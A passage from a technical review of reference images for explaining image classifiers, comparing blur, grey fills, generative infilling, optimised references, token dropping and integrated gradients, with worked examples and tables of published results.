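These are the ImageNet results, and lower is better in both columns. Only the last row compares infilling with blur. Infilling improved localisation by only about 7 pictures in every 2,000. It improved the deletion score by 14%, about as much as for the grey methods, and by 6% on Places365, a collection of scenes. (The paper claims that infilled MP2 beat every other method on deletion, but infilled LIME scored better in its own figures.) Infilled MP2 was also more consistent than the blurred version when the researchers changed the size of the mask.

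In preliminary runs, Agarwal and Nguyen found that infilling did not improve the heat maps from the original 2017 search. They attribute this to the penalties for size and raggedness, which influence the mask so strongly that the content of the fill hardly matters. They removed those penalties to create MP2.

Their most direct evidence against blur comes from a different experiment. They took 1,000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation network and filled the outline in four ways. Then they ran Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, on the results:

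| Content of the bird's outline | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Infilled background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The blurred birds were three times as recognisable as the infilled ones. Grey also made the birds less recognisable than blur did, even though it shows their outline. Noise would be the best choice if removing the bird were the only aim, but no one who favours infilling recommends it. Their case for infilling is therefore that it makes the bird less recognisable than blur does and also produces a picture that looks like a photograph. Even the infilled birds are recognised well above chance, perhaps because the habitat suggests the species or because the segmentation missed part of the bird.

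Grey fills produced the clearest artefacts. When the grey square (here 53 × 53 pixels) lay entirely outside the object's box, the class probability still changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an infilled square. The classifier gave about a fifth of LIME's greyed-out pictures one of three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). These results make a strong case against grey fills, but they provide no evidence about blur, which neither method used.

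### What a second model costs

In tests on 50 bird photographs, Agarwal and Nguyen found that the infiller DeepFill-v1 was good at painting background over a missing bird, but when given only the bird, it pasted feathers and beaks into the background. This directly affects Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, because its standard setting looks for the smallest region that keeps the score up, which often leaves the infiller with little more than the object. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore look for the smallest deletion that lowers the score. Chang and colleagues had tried that and rejected it because it gave them more artefacts.

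A defender of blur can object that a generator's errors could enter the explanation. If the infiller paints feathers into the background, a high "bird" score may reflect that mistake, and the heat map can't show which of the two networks was responsible. Blur has one parameter and needs no second model. Chang and colleagues concede that their method can only be as good as the generator, and expect it to improve as generators do. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection about counterfactual explanations, which change a picture just enough to alter the classifier's decision. They argue that methods using extra encoders and generators neglect the classifier's own feature space.

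Infilling is also slow. DeepFill-v1 took 0.2 seconds to process a 512 × 512 pixel image on a graphics card. The sliding square visits 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions, so at that rate infilling them one at a time takes about 15 minutes per photograph for the infilling alone, whereas a blurred copy only has to be computed once.

### The snow behind the husky

Better generators would paint fewer stray feathers, but they would not answer the objection in *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024). Its example is a hypothetical classifier that recognises a husky only by the snow in the background. A correct heat map would mark the snow. Testing that map with the deletion score means removing the snow first, but the infiller paints snow back in because snow surrounds the hole. When the dog is later removed, the infiller replaces it with more snow.

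Suppose the classifier gives 0.90 for "husky" whenever there is snow and 0.10 otherwise. Filling the snow with grey lowers the score to 0.10, so the snow gets an attribution of 0.80. Infilling replaces the snow with more snow, so the score stays at 0.90 and the snow's attribution is zero. The dog's attribution is also zero, so the map is blank even though the classifier depends entirely on the snow.

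Chang and colleagues had treated this ability to restore missing content as a strength. They removed random pixels from 1,000 pictures and found that the two generators preserved the class probability much better than blur, grey or noise. Scattered holes shouldn't hide an object, so a good fill should restore it. But with the husky, the generator restores the evidence being tested, and a more capable generator will restore it more reliably.

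Supporters of infilling reply that, by their formula, an attribution measures what a region adds beyond its context. One patch of snow adds nothing if the surrounding snow already implies it, so zero is the correct score, just as 0.20 was the correct score for the heron's head in the earlier example. If a mask removed all the snow and left only the dog, the infiller might fill the space with a lawn, and the score would fall. This defends the calculation, but a developer who needs to find out that the classifier relies on snow still gets a blank map.

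The example doesn't support blur either. A Gaussian blur leaves an even white area white, so a classifier that responds to large white areas would still respond to the blurred snow. Blur does avoid replacing the dog with more snow, because it leaves a dog-coloured smudge.

In Picard and colleagues' second example, the infiller is a diffusion model. One attribution method had selected pixels that looked random, and another had selected a structured region. The diffusion model filled both sets of holes with nearly the same content, so the two methods would get nearly identical deletion scores. As with the feathers, the infiller's contribution is hard to separate from the classifier's.

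### An image that is empty to the classifier

Picard and colleagues conclude that a reference image should depend on the classifier and not on the picture being explained. Blurred and infilled references both depend on the picture. Plain colours are not matched to the classifier, and a grey square that looks empty to people may not be neutral for a network. A ResNet-50 confidently assigned classes to several of the plain references they tried.

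Their alternative is to compute an image that leaves the classifier with nothing to work on. A classifier of this kind ends with a layer that takes a list of activations, multiplies them by weights and adds a constant for each class. If all the activations are zero, only the constants remain, and the scores contain no information about the picture. The task is to find such an image:

φ* = argmin over φ of ‖ f_ℓ( F⁻¹( r · e^{iφ} ) ) ‖²

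x* = F⁻¹( r · e^{iφ*} )

The formulas describe the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude r, which sets its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. The inverse Fourier transform F⁻¹ adds the waves up into pixels. The function f_ℓ is the network up to the penultimate layer, and the squared double bars denote the sum of its squared activations. The program adjusts only the phases to minimise this sum, which drives the activations towards zero. It fixes the magnitudes at the average for the dataset, so the result has as much coarse and fine detail as a typical photograph. The finished image x* serves as the reference for every picture.

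Picard and colleagues report that this image removes information while staying closer to the training images than existing references do. The eleven references they list for comparison include noise, flat colours and shuffled pixels but no Gaussian blur, so the result doesn't show that their image is better than a blurred copy.

The objective is also limited to making activations small when the network receives the whole reference image. Deletion and occlusion place pieces of that image next to pieces of a photograph, and in a nonlinear network those pieces may not keep activations small. The objective also does not control the seams where the computed texture meets the photograph, whereas a blurred fill at least roughly matches the colours on the other side of the border.

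A model-specific image also has practical drawbacks. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may stop short of the best solution. It also needs access to the network's internal activations, whereas anyone who can submit a picture and read the score can use blur. The nine models they tried produced very different images, depending on architecture, training data and augmentation, so someone comparing the heat maps of two classifiers would be comparing results from two references. The advantages are that the method needs no second network, which could add snow or feathers, and that the optimisation has to be run only once per classifier.

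### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

For some classifiers, removal doesn't require a reference image. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses vision transformers, which cut a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The paper removes part of the picture by deleting that part's tokens after this step and passing the rest to the later layers, which accept any number of tokens.

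Jain and colleagues compared dropping patches from a transformer's input with blacking them out for a ResNet-50, using 10,000 ImageNet pictures. As more patches turned black, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the picture was black, they were largely unrelated to its content. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. It also did much better than the ResNet when its patches were blacked out instead of dropped, so part of the advantage comes from the architecture.

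They also tried blur on the ResNet. It reduced the bias compared with flat colours but didn't remove it, and they could still roughly tell the class of a fully blurred picture by eye. Their blur was weaker than the stated σ of 10, because the 21-pixel kernel reaches only 10 pixels from the centre and cuts off the tails of the bell curve. The actual spread is about 5.6 pixels, so stripes repeating about every 30 pixels keep half their contrast. With a full kernel, stripes would need to repeat every 53 pixels to keep that much. Their finding that blur leaks information is probably right, but it overstates the leak at a true σ of 10.

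Dropping tokens also has limits. It removes whole patches, so removing a region with an irregular outline means removing every patch it touches. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the shape of the hole is still available to the network in principle. A token is also either present or absent, so the technique can't be used with the soft masks of Fong and Vedaldi's search. Jain and colleagues ran that search on the ResNet, and the masks did no better than random ones. But they used black instead of blur, so the result isn't evidence against blurred masks.

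The biggest restriction is that a ResNet has no tokens to drop. Its owner could explain a transformer instead, but that is a different classifier and behaves differently. In one test, Jain and colleagues removed the regions that LIME had marked as important for the ResNet and ran the transformer on the rest of the image. Its predictions hardly changed, much as when they removed randomly chosen regions. Removing the regions that LIME had marked for the transformer itself changed its predictions far more.

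### Training the classifier on damaged pictures

Retraining a ResNet on images with missing parts brings such images into its training distribution. Jain and colleagues did this by blacking out half the patches during training. The retrained ResNet changed its predictions much less often when patches were removed, and its LIME maps did better than random ones, which the original ResNet's had not. Retraining the transformer made little difference, because dropping tokens had little effect on its predictions even before retraining.

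In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) set randomly chosen pixels to zero in half of the training batches, up to 30% of them for ImageNet, along with some squares up to 10 pixels wide. (Zero is mid-grey on ImageNet, where they scale pixel values from −1 to 1.) They then deleted pixels in order of importance and in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means the attribution method separates important pixels from unimportant ones more clearly.

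| Attribution method, ImageNet or Food101 | Ordinary training | Training with missing pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, ImageNet | 15.9 | 61.8 |
| Integrated gradients, Food101 | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Food101 | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Integrated gradients gives pixels positive or negative scores, while squared SmoothGrad, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the picture, gives only positive ones. In the retrained networks, removing pixels with negative scores raised the class score, as it should if they were evidence against the class. In ordinary networks, removing them lowered the class score immediately. Brocki and Chung think the disturbance from the missing pixels had hidden the effect there.

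That is a plausible reading, but they computed the heat maps on the retrained networks as well. The attribution method may have already been right and the old test too noisy to show it, or the retrained networks may be easier to explain. The areas alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

An explanation of a retrained classifier generally doesn't explain the original. Jain and colleagues call the retrained network a surrogate and warn that findings about it may not hold for the original. Their results support this, since the original and retrained ResNets responded very differently to missing patches. Brocki and Chung make a similar criticism of an older test called ROAR, which removes the pixels an attribution method ranks highest and then trains a new network on what is left. If the new network does well, the remaining pixels contain useful information, but the original network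 may never have used it.

Brocki and Chung train only once and use that network throughout. If people also deploy that network, the explanation describes the right classifier and the objection no longer applies. However, their training lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food101. Retraining isn't an option for a classifier that is already in use or belongs to someone else, and a defender of blur can fairly say that the retrained network is then another second model.

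Retraining may also protect less than it seems to. Brocki and Chung expect their training to help only against random damage, but a mask search selects the pattern that lowers the score most. They suggest adding adversarial training, which exposes the network to worst-case changes.

Retraining and blur can be combined. Brocki and Chung mention blurring as another kind of damage to train on, though their experiments only set pixels to zero. Training on blurred images would make partly blurred pictures familiar to the classifier. But the classifier might also get better at recognising blurred objects, and a blurred reference would then hide even less from it.

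## The case that each reference image asks a different question

Supporters of blur and supporters of infilling both want a reference image that represents missing content as well as possible. Other researchers doubt that any one image can represent it for every purpose, because an attribution explains the difference between the input's score and the reference's score. Changing the reference changes the comparison, so two different heat maps of the same picture can both be correct. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the main case for this view as it applies to images. It argues that every reference involves its own assumption about what "missing" means.

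Different reference images can produce very different maps. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan explained a classifier's score for a photograph of a baboon using three reference images. With a greyscale copy of the photograph, the map highlighted the baboon's pink face and bottom. With a black image, it highlighted the light-coloured parts, and with a blurred copy, the head and limbs. The greyscale copy lacks only colour, so its map shows what colour contributed to the score, and we shouldn't expect it to look like the other two.

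### Integrated gradients and completeness

Most of this debate concerns integrated gradients, because the method's formula explicitly includes the reference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to fix a fault in plain gradient maps. The paper gives the example of a function of one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, even though f would drop to 0 if x were 0. An image classifier's output often flattens in the same way once the classifier is confident.

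Integrated gradients looks at the whole route from the reference to the input. For pixel i it computes

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the class score, x the input and x′ the reference. As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades from the reference to the input, and the integral is the average gradient along that path. In the one-input example with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the function.

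That agreement holds in general and goes by the name of completeness:

Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

Each small step along the route changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times its change in value. Adding up these changes in score gives the total change. Programs replace the integral with a sum over points on the route, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. They advise using more points if the total is further off.

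Completeness holds for any reference, as Sturmfels and colleagues stress. The check can catch a sloppy calculation but not a badly chosen reference.

### The search for a neutral reference

Sundararajan and colleagues thought that most networks have a natural reference. They reasoned that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent, and for object recognition they took a black image to represent the absence of everything in the picture. They recommend checking that the reference scores close to zero. If it does, the attributions add up to roughly F(x), the network's score for the image, and one can read them as dividing up that score without mentioning the reference. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines the reference as an uninformative input, such as a black image, with a score near zero.

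A low score isn't enough to make an image a suitable reference. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero. If that picture were the reference for explaining an image of an elephant, the resulting map would be full of traces of the microscope. For this reason, Sundararajan and colleagues also require that the reference contain no signal, but they admit that a black image and an image of noise both meet this condition.

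*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives an example showing that the problem doesn't depend on such trickery. The example uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), where it equals 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives each input ½. With (1, 0), it gives the second input all the credit, because the first never changes. The function is zero at both references and both sets of attributions add up to 1, so neither the low score nor completeness can favour one reference over the other. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the two results answer different comparison questions.

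Mathematical axioms don't settle which reference image to use either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, such as treating interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides new sets of axioms that do single the method out. Those axioms support taking a straight path from the reference image to the input image, but they take the reference image as given.

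### Why black pixels get nothing from a black reference

The factor (x_i − x′_i) in the formula is zero wherever the input matches the reference. A black reference therefore gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, no matter how much the classifier relies on it. Sturmfels and colleagues show an example in which the classifier correctly identifies a killer whale, but the attribution map leaves out the whale's black parts. A reference of any other constant colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour.

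The clearest example comes from medicine. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it predicts a high risk for a patient whose blood sugar is 0. An explanation that uses all zeros as the reference gives the blood sugar no importance, although it is the fatal value.

*A-FMI* (2021) shows the effect with both white and black references. With a white reference, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave more weight to the black background of a picture than to the white dog in front of it. With a black reference, they emphasised the white background around some green apples. The paper treats this as unreliability, on the grounds that explanations should stay the same when something outside the model changes, and it proposes a method whose maps vary less. Whether less variation is better depends on whether the reference is part of the question or something that should not affect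 the explanation. If the question is how the picture differs from a white image, the white dog is the part that hasn't changed.

### What a blurred reference favours

A blurred copy has no single colour, so it doesn't rule out any colour in advance. It does favour pixels that differ from their neighbours, as Sturmfels and colleagues warn. A linear classifier, with a weight w_i for each pixel and a constant b, makes the reason easy to see:

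F(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b

The gradient for pixel i is w_i everywhere, so its average along any route is also w_i, and the attribution becomes

IG_i = w_i × (x_i − blurred x_i)

Subtracting a blurred copy of a picture from the original is a standard high-pass filter, which removes broad shading and keeps fine detail. At σ = 10, the subtraction keeps 4% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 224 pixels, 47% at 56 pixels and 92% at 28 pixels. The attribution is this filtered picture multiplied by the weights.

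With a blur of σ = 10 pixels, the pixels right beside a straight edge between two flat areas differ from their blurred values by half the brightness step. The difference falls to 16% of the step 10 pixels from the edge and to 2% at 20 pixels. A large, evenly coloured object therefore gets credit in a band along its outline and almost none in its interior.

An example with six pixels in a row can be checked by hand. The image is x = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), dark on the left and bright on the right. The classifier is linear, with weights w = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and no added constant, so it sums the last three pixels and returns 2.4. The blur replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, using an end pixel's own value for its missing neighbour.

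| Reference | Pixels of the reference | Its score | Attributions of the last three pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | all 0 | 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Average of the picture | all 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| White | all 1 | 3 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Colour of the bright half | all 0.8 | 2.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Blurred copy | 0.2, 0.2, 0.35, 0.65, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.15 |

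The first three pixels get zero credit in every row because their weights are zero. The classifier treats the last three pixels identically, and they get equal credit with each constant reference. With the blurred copy, the pixel at the edge gets all the credit because it is the only pixel the classifier uses that blurring changed.

The last row correctly shows only what sharpness adds to the score. The original image scores 2.4 and the blurred copy scores 2.25, so sharpness adds 0.15, all of it at the edge. Reading the row as "the classifier looks at the edge" is a mistake, because this classifier has no means of detecting edges.

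The reference's score is therefore worth reporting next to any map. If a photograph has a class probability of 0.90 and its blurred copy still has 0.32, the average that Agarwal and Nguyen measured, the map divides up only the difference, 0.58. It does not show where the other 0.32 comes from.

The same arithmetic applies to methods that use masks. If a mask replaces a region with its blurred version, the score of a linear classifier falls by the sum of w_i × (x_i − blurred x_i) over that region. Blurring the last two of the six pixels doesn't change the score, so they would also appear unimportant in an occlusion test with a blurred fill.

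### What changes in a real network

In a non-linear network the gradient varies along the route, so a pixel's attribution is an average gradient multiplied by the difference between the pixel's original and blurred values. That difference is the same for every network and class. A pixel whose difference is zero gets zero attribution, even if the network relies on that pixel, as in the example of the husky and the snow.

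The average gradient can change the attributions considerably elsewhere. A pixel that differs only slightly from its surroundings can outrank one on a sharp edge if the network is much more sensitive to it, and two pixels on the same edge can get opposite signs. A map made with a blurred reference therefore shows more than the edges, but its values always include the high-pass filtered image as a factor.

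Changing the reference also changes the average gradient, because the route from the reference to the image passes through different pictures. In the plots that Sturmfels and colleagues made for Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, the class score rises early and then flattens, so the largest gradients come from pictures close to the reference. With a black reference, much of the map reflects how the network responds to very dark photographs, which may be largely unrelated to how it responds to ordinary ones.

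### A route of decreasing blur

Blur Integrated Gradients, the method of Xu and colleagues, replaces the fade with a gradual sharpening. If L(α) is the picture blurred by an amount α, the attribution of pixel i is

BlurIG_i = ∫ from α = ∞ to 0 of ∂F(L(α))/∂L_i × ∂L_i/∂α dα

At each level of blur, the formula multiplies the network's sensitivity to the pixel by the rate at which the pixel changes as the picture sharpens.

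Xu and colleagues claim that this removes the need to choose a reference for images and sounds. It does remove the choice among black, white and noise, and it also shows at which level of blur the score appears, which a single map from ordinary integrated gradients can't show. Most of the score for a steel arch bridge appeared as σ fell from 6 to 3 pixels, while most of the score for a Maltese dog appeared as σ fell from 3 to 0. Their explanation is that the network can recognise a bridge from coarse structure but needs fine detail to tell one breed of dog from another.

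However, the user still has to choose a finite maximum for the blur. By completeness, the attributions add up to the score of the input minus the score of the most blurred picture, so that picture is still a reference. For a linear classifier, the route makes no difference, and each pixel gets w_i × (x_i − most blurred x_i). In the six-pixel example, a maximum of one blur pass gives the last three pixels 0.15, 0 and 0, as before. Two passes give 0.19, 0.04 and 0. With unlimited passes, the picture becomes a uniform 0.5 and each of the three pixels gets 0.3, the same as with the average colour. The maximum is therefore still a parameter, and it determines whether the map shows an edge or an area.

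They also claim that sharpening produces no artefacts, because blurring a picture never creates new peaks or troughs of brightness. A noise reference does create them, and they blame this for spurious spots in the map of a starfish. But the guarantee covers only brightness, and a picture can come to resemble another class without gaining any new peaks. Xu and colleagues recorded the last wrong label that the network gave before it settled on the right one. For lemons on the blur route, this was most often "ping-pong ball". A blurred lemon apparently gives the network some evidence for a ball that the sharp lemon doesn't.

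They used these last wrong labels to test how natural each route is. Across 100 classes with 50 pictures each, they measured how far the wrong label was from the right one in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. The average distance was 8.59 steps for the blur route and 9.17 for a fade from noise. This modestly favours blur, but distance in WordNet can miss visual similarity. A ping-pong ball and a lemon, for example, look alike but are far apart in the tree.

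They also compared the maps with boxes people had drawn around objects in 9,684 ImageNet pictures, and with outlines of disease in 141 retinal photographs of people with diabetes. Higher AUC and F1 scores mean a closer match. AUC is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area ranks above a random pixel outside it, and F1 measures how well the map and the marked area overlap.

| Method and reference | ImageNet AUC | ImageNet F1 | Retina AUC | Retina F1 |
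|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, noise | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white averaged | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

Blur does best on ImageNet by a small margin. On the retinal images it has the highest AUC but the lowest F1, so its ranking depends on the measure. These scores measure agreement with people about where the object is, not whether a map describes the classifier correctly. Xu and colleagues note that their method is biased towards shape, just as ordinary integrated gradients is biased towards colours that contrast with the reference.

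### Averaging over several references

If every reference overlooks something, one remedy is to make several maps and average them. Xu and colleagues credit XRAI, a method by Kapishnikov and colleagues, with averaging over a black and a white image. Erion and colleagues went further with expected gradients, which averages over a whole distribution D of references:

EG_i = E[ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

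In the version that Sturmfels and colleagues discuss most favourably, D is the training set. To explain the classifier's output for a picture of a heron, the program draws a random training photograph, perhaps of a school bus, and a random α, say 0.3. It blends 30% of the heron picture with 70% of the bus picture, computes the gradient at that blend, and multiplies it by the difference between the two pictures. It repeats this with new draws, 500 in their figures, and averages the results. They found that the total approaches its correct value more slowly than with a single reference.

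*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the matching form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to the input's score minus the references' average score. If one training picture in a thousand shows a heron, the average "heron" probability over the training set should be about 0.001, so the map accounts for nearly the whole score. The comparison is now between this picture and typical training pictures.

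Averaging makes it unlikely that a pixel matches its reference in every draw. For a linear classifier, though, the average attribution is w_i × (x_i − average x′_i), which is what a single average image would give. In the six-pixel example, black gives the bright pixels 0.8 each and white gives them −0.2. The average is 0.3, the same as for a mid-grey reference, and a mid-grey pixel would get zero. Sturmfels and colleagues also try noise centred on the picture's own pixel values. This averages back to the picture itself, so every pixel of a linear classifier would get zero if no values were cut off at black or white. In a real network the gradients differ from one reference to the next, so these results don't hold exactly. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether they have simply postponed the problem, and to a large extent they have, because the user still has to choose D.

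### Several maps and no rule for choosing

The obvious objection to this view is that it leaves people with several heat maps and no way to choose among them. Someone who asks why a network called a picture a heron wants one answer. Sturmfels and colleagues ran ablation tests but don't name a best reference, because they doubt that such tests can decide the matter. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, also found no universal answer for tabular data. They tried six kinds of reference on five datasets with four attribution methods, and none was best throughout.

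Choosing the map that looks best doesn't solve the problem. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate this with images of handwritten digits, in which they set the brightness of the top-left corner according to the digit. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a map that followed the digit and looked more sensible than the correct one. A user who tries five references and keeps the most convincing map is likely to be misled in the same way.

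The reply is that the user's question supplies the rule, which is the advice Shrikumar and colleagues had given for DeepLIFT. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) takes a similar view of both methods: they measure a feature's contribution relative to that of its reference value, so another value addresses another question. For pictures, the match between question and reference might look like this:

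| What the user wants to know | Suitable reference | Pixels that get no credit |
|---|---|---|
| What does colour add? | Greyscale copy | Pixels that are already grey |
| What does fine detail add? | Blurred copy | Pixels equal to their blurred value |
| What does light add to darkness? | Black image | Black pixels |
| What sets this picture apart from the usual ones? | Many training pictures | None for certain, except in special cases such as a linear classifier |

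The user's question can also determine the blur width. A blur of σ = 5 halves the contrast of patterns with a period of about 27 pixels, so it suits someone interested in detail finer than that. Users can fix the reference before looking at any maps to avoid choosing one because they like its map. Sarpong and Commey want every study to state its reference, and they count dependence on the reference as a failure only if the researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the one true attribution. They are not fully consistent, since they also call a zero reference "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average one.

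This reply works well for people who already have a comparison in mind, but many don't. A doctor who asks which part of a scan led to a diagnosis would want the reference image to remove the suspicious region altogether, not just its sharpness. Some references serve that purpose better than others, because a blurred copy may still show the disease. Experiments can measure whether it does.

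## Does blurring remove the evidence the classifier uses?

Whether a blurred scan still shows the disease depends first on how strong the blur is, and published blur widths (σ) range from 3 to 20 pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues call their σ of 20 "somewhat arbitrary" in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Petsiuk and colleagues say only that their insertion test starts from a highly blurred image, but Brunke and colleagues give the σ for that test as 5. Brocki and Chung (2022) used a σ of 14 in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*.

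| Blur width σ | Used by | Input width | Half-contrast period | Period as share of input width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | Samek and colleagues | 227 pixels | 16 pixels | 7% |
| 5 pixels | Petsiuk and colleagues | 224 pixels | 27 pixels | 12% |
| 10 pixels | Fong and Vedaldi | 224 pixels | 53 pixels | 24% |
| 14 pixels | Brocki and Chung | 224 pixels | 75 pixels | 33% |
| 20 pixels | *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* | 299 pixels | 107 pixels | 36% |

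Stripes that repeat at the half-contrast period keep half their contrast, and finer stripes lose more. (Samek and colleagues' 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels made up 15.7% of the picture, which implies an input 227 pixels wide. Inception V4, the network Sturmfels and colleagues used, normally takes 299.)

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the same σ blurs a small picture more strongly than a large one. On a 224-pixel input, Sturmfels and colleagues' blur would have a σ of 15, hardly more than Brocki and Chung's. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), a study of classifiers for microscope images of cells, gives a rule for converting widths when a picture changes size:

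σ before resizing = σ after resizing × original width / resized width

Blurring a 1,000-pixel photograph at σ = 10 and then shrinking it to 224 pixels is equivalent to applying a σ of only 2.2 at the smaller size. Conversely, *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) illustrates blur on CIFAR pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. Its strongest example has a σ of 1, equivalent to 7 on a 224-pixel input.

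### Kernels that cut the blur short

Programs usually store the Gaussian weights in a square grid called a kernel. At σ = 10, the kernel has to be about 61 pixels wide to reach 3σ on each side. A smaller kernel cuts off the outer weights and weakens the blur, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment. *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022) shows a picture blurred at σ = 6 with kernels from 5 × 5 to 11 × 11 pixels. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which introduces an attribution method, uses σ = 5 with an 11 × 11 kernel. Adding up the weights that fit into each kernel gives the actual spread:

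| Source | Stated σ | Kernel | Actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* | 6 | 5 × 5 | 1.4 pixels |
| *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* | 6 | 11 × 11 | 3.0 pixels |
| *Poly-CAM* | 5 | 11 × 11 | 2.9 pixels |
| Jain and colleagues | 10 | 21 × 21 | 5.6 pixels |

Petsiuk and colleagues probably used the same kernel as *Poly-CAM*, which follows their test procedure and uses the σ that Brunke and colleagues attribute to them. If so, their half-contrast period was about 17 pixels, not 27, and their "highly blurred" picture was about as sharp as Samek and colleagues' at σ = 3. This would help explain why Qi and colleagues found that a classifier sometimes still had some confidence in the class when given that picture.

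### What counts as removed

Brunke and colleagues, who worked with ResNet-50, want the reference image to give the target class a probability near zero. They warn that a σ of 3 or 5 can leave it "much greater than 0", so they chose 10, which they say lowers it to about zero. Agarwal and Nguyen's average of 0.32 at the same σ is hard to reconcile with this. A shortened kernel could produce such a gap. So could a different selection of images, since Brunke and colleagues give no average over a dataset. Until someone repeats both measurements with the same kernel, it isn't safe to assume that σ = 10 hides the class.

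Brocki and Chung tested this more systematically by blurring whole ImageNet pictures at increasing widths and measuring ResNet-50's accuracy at each. They chose a width of 14 because they required accuracy to fall to zero on completely blurred pictures. This is the best justification for any width in the first table, but it comes from one network and an average over all classes. Accuracy also depends only on the top-ranked class. If a blurred picture of a heron scores 0.30 for "fountain" and 0.25 for "heron", it counts as an error, even though the picture still gives the network substantial evidence for a heron.

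A low probability can mislead too, because the probabilities of all the classes must add up to 1. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "heron" and "fog bank". If the heron's logit is 8 and the fog bank's is 5, the heron's probability is 0.95. If blurring the picture leaves the heron's logit at 8 but raises the fog bank's to 13, the heron's probability drops to 0.007. It drops because the blur has added evidence for fog, even though it has removed none of the evidence for a heron.

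Picard and colleagues measure information removal by how far the logits fall overall as the reference image replaces the picture. They also want the classifier to give every class nearly the same logit on the complete reference image. The blurred heron would fail this test because its logit for fog is high, but it would pass the tests based on accuracy and on the target's probability.

A network can also misclassify a picture that still contains plenty of evidence. *Blurring Fools the Network* (2020) uses Gaussian blur to attack ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. In one demonstration, the stated σ is 10 but the kernel is only 9 pixels wide, so the actual spread is about 2.5 pixels. The attack changes the network's answer but not the label people would give the picture, and the network has relatively low confidence in its wrong answers. An explanation concerns the evidence the classifier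 can use, so people's ability to recognise the object matters little. But when such a weak blur causes errors, the picture's unfamiliar look may be as much to blame as the lost detail.

### What survives a strong blur

Blurring leaves a picture's average colour practically unchanged, however wide the blur. It preserves coarse layout, such as a bright sky over dark water, almost as well. A pattern that repeats once across the whole picture keeps 93% of its contrast at σ = 14 on a 224-pixel input, and 92% at σ = 20 on a 299-pixel input.

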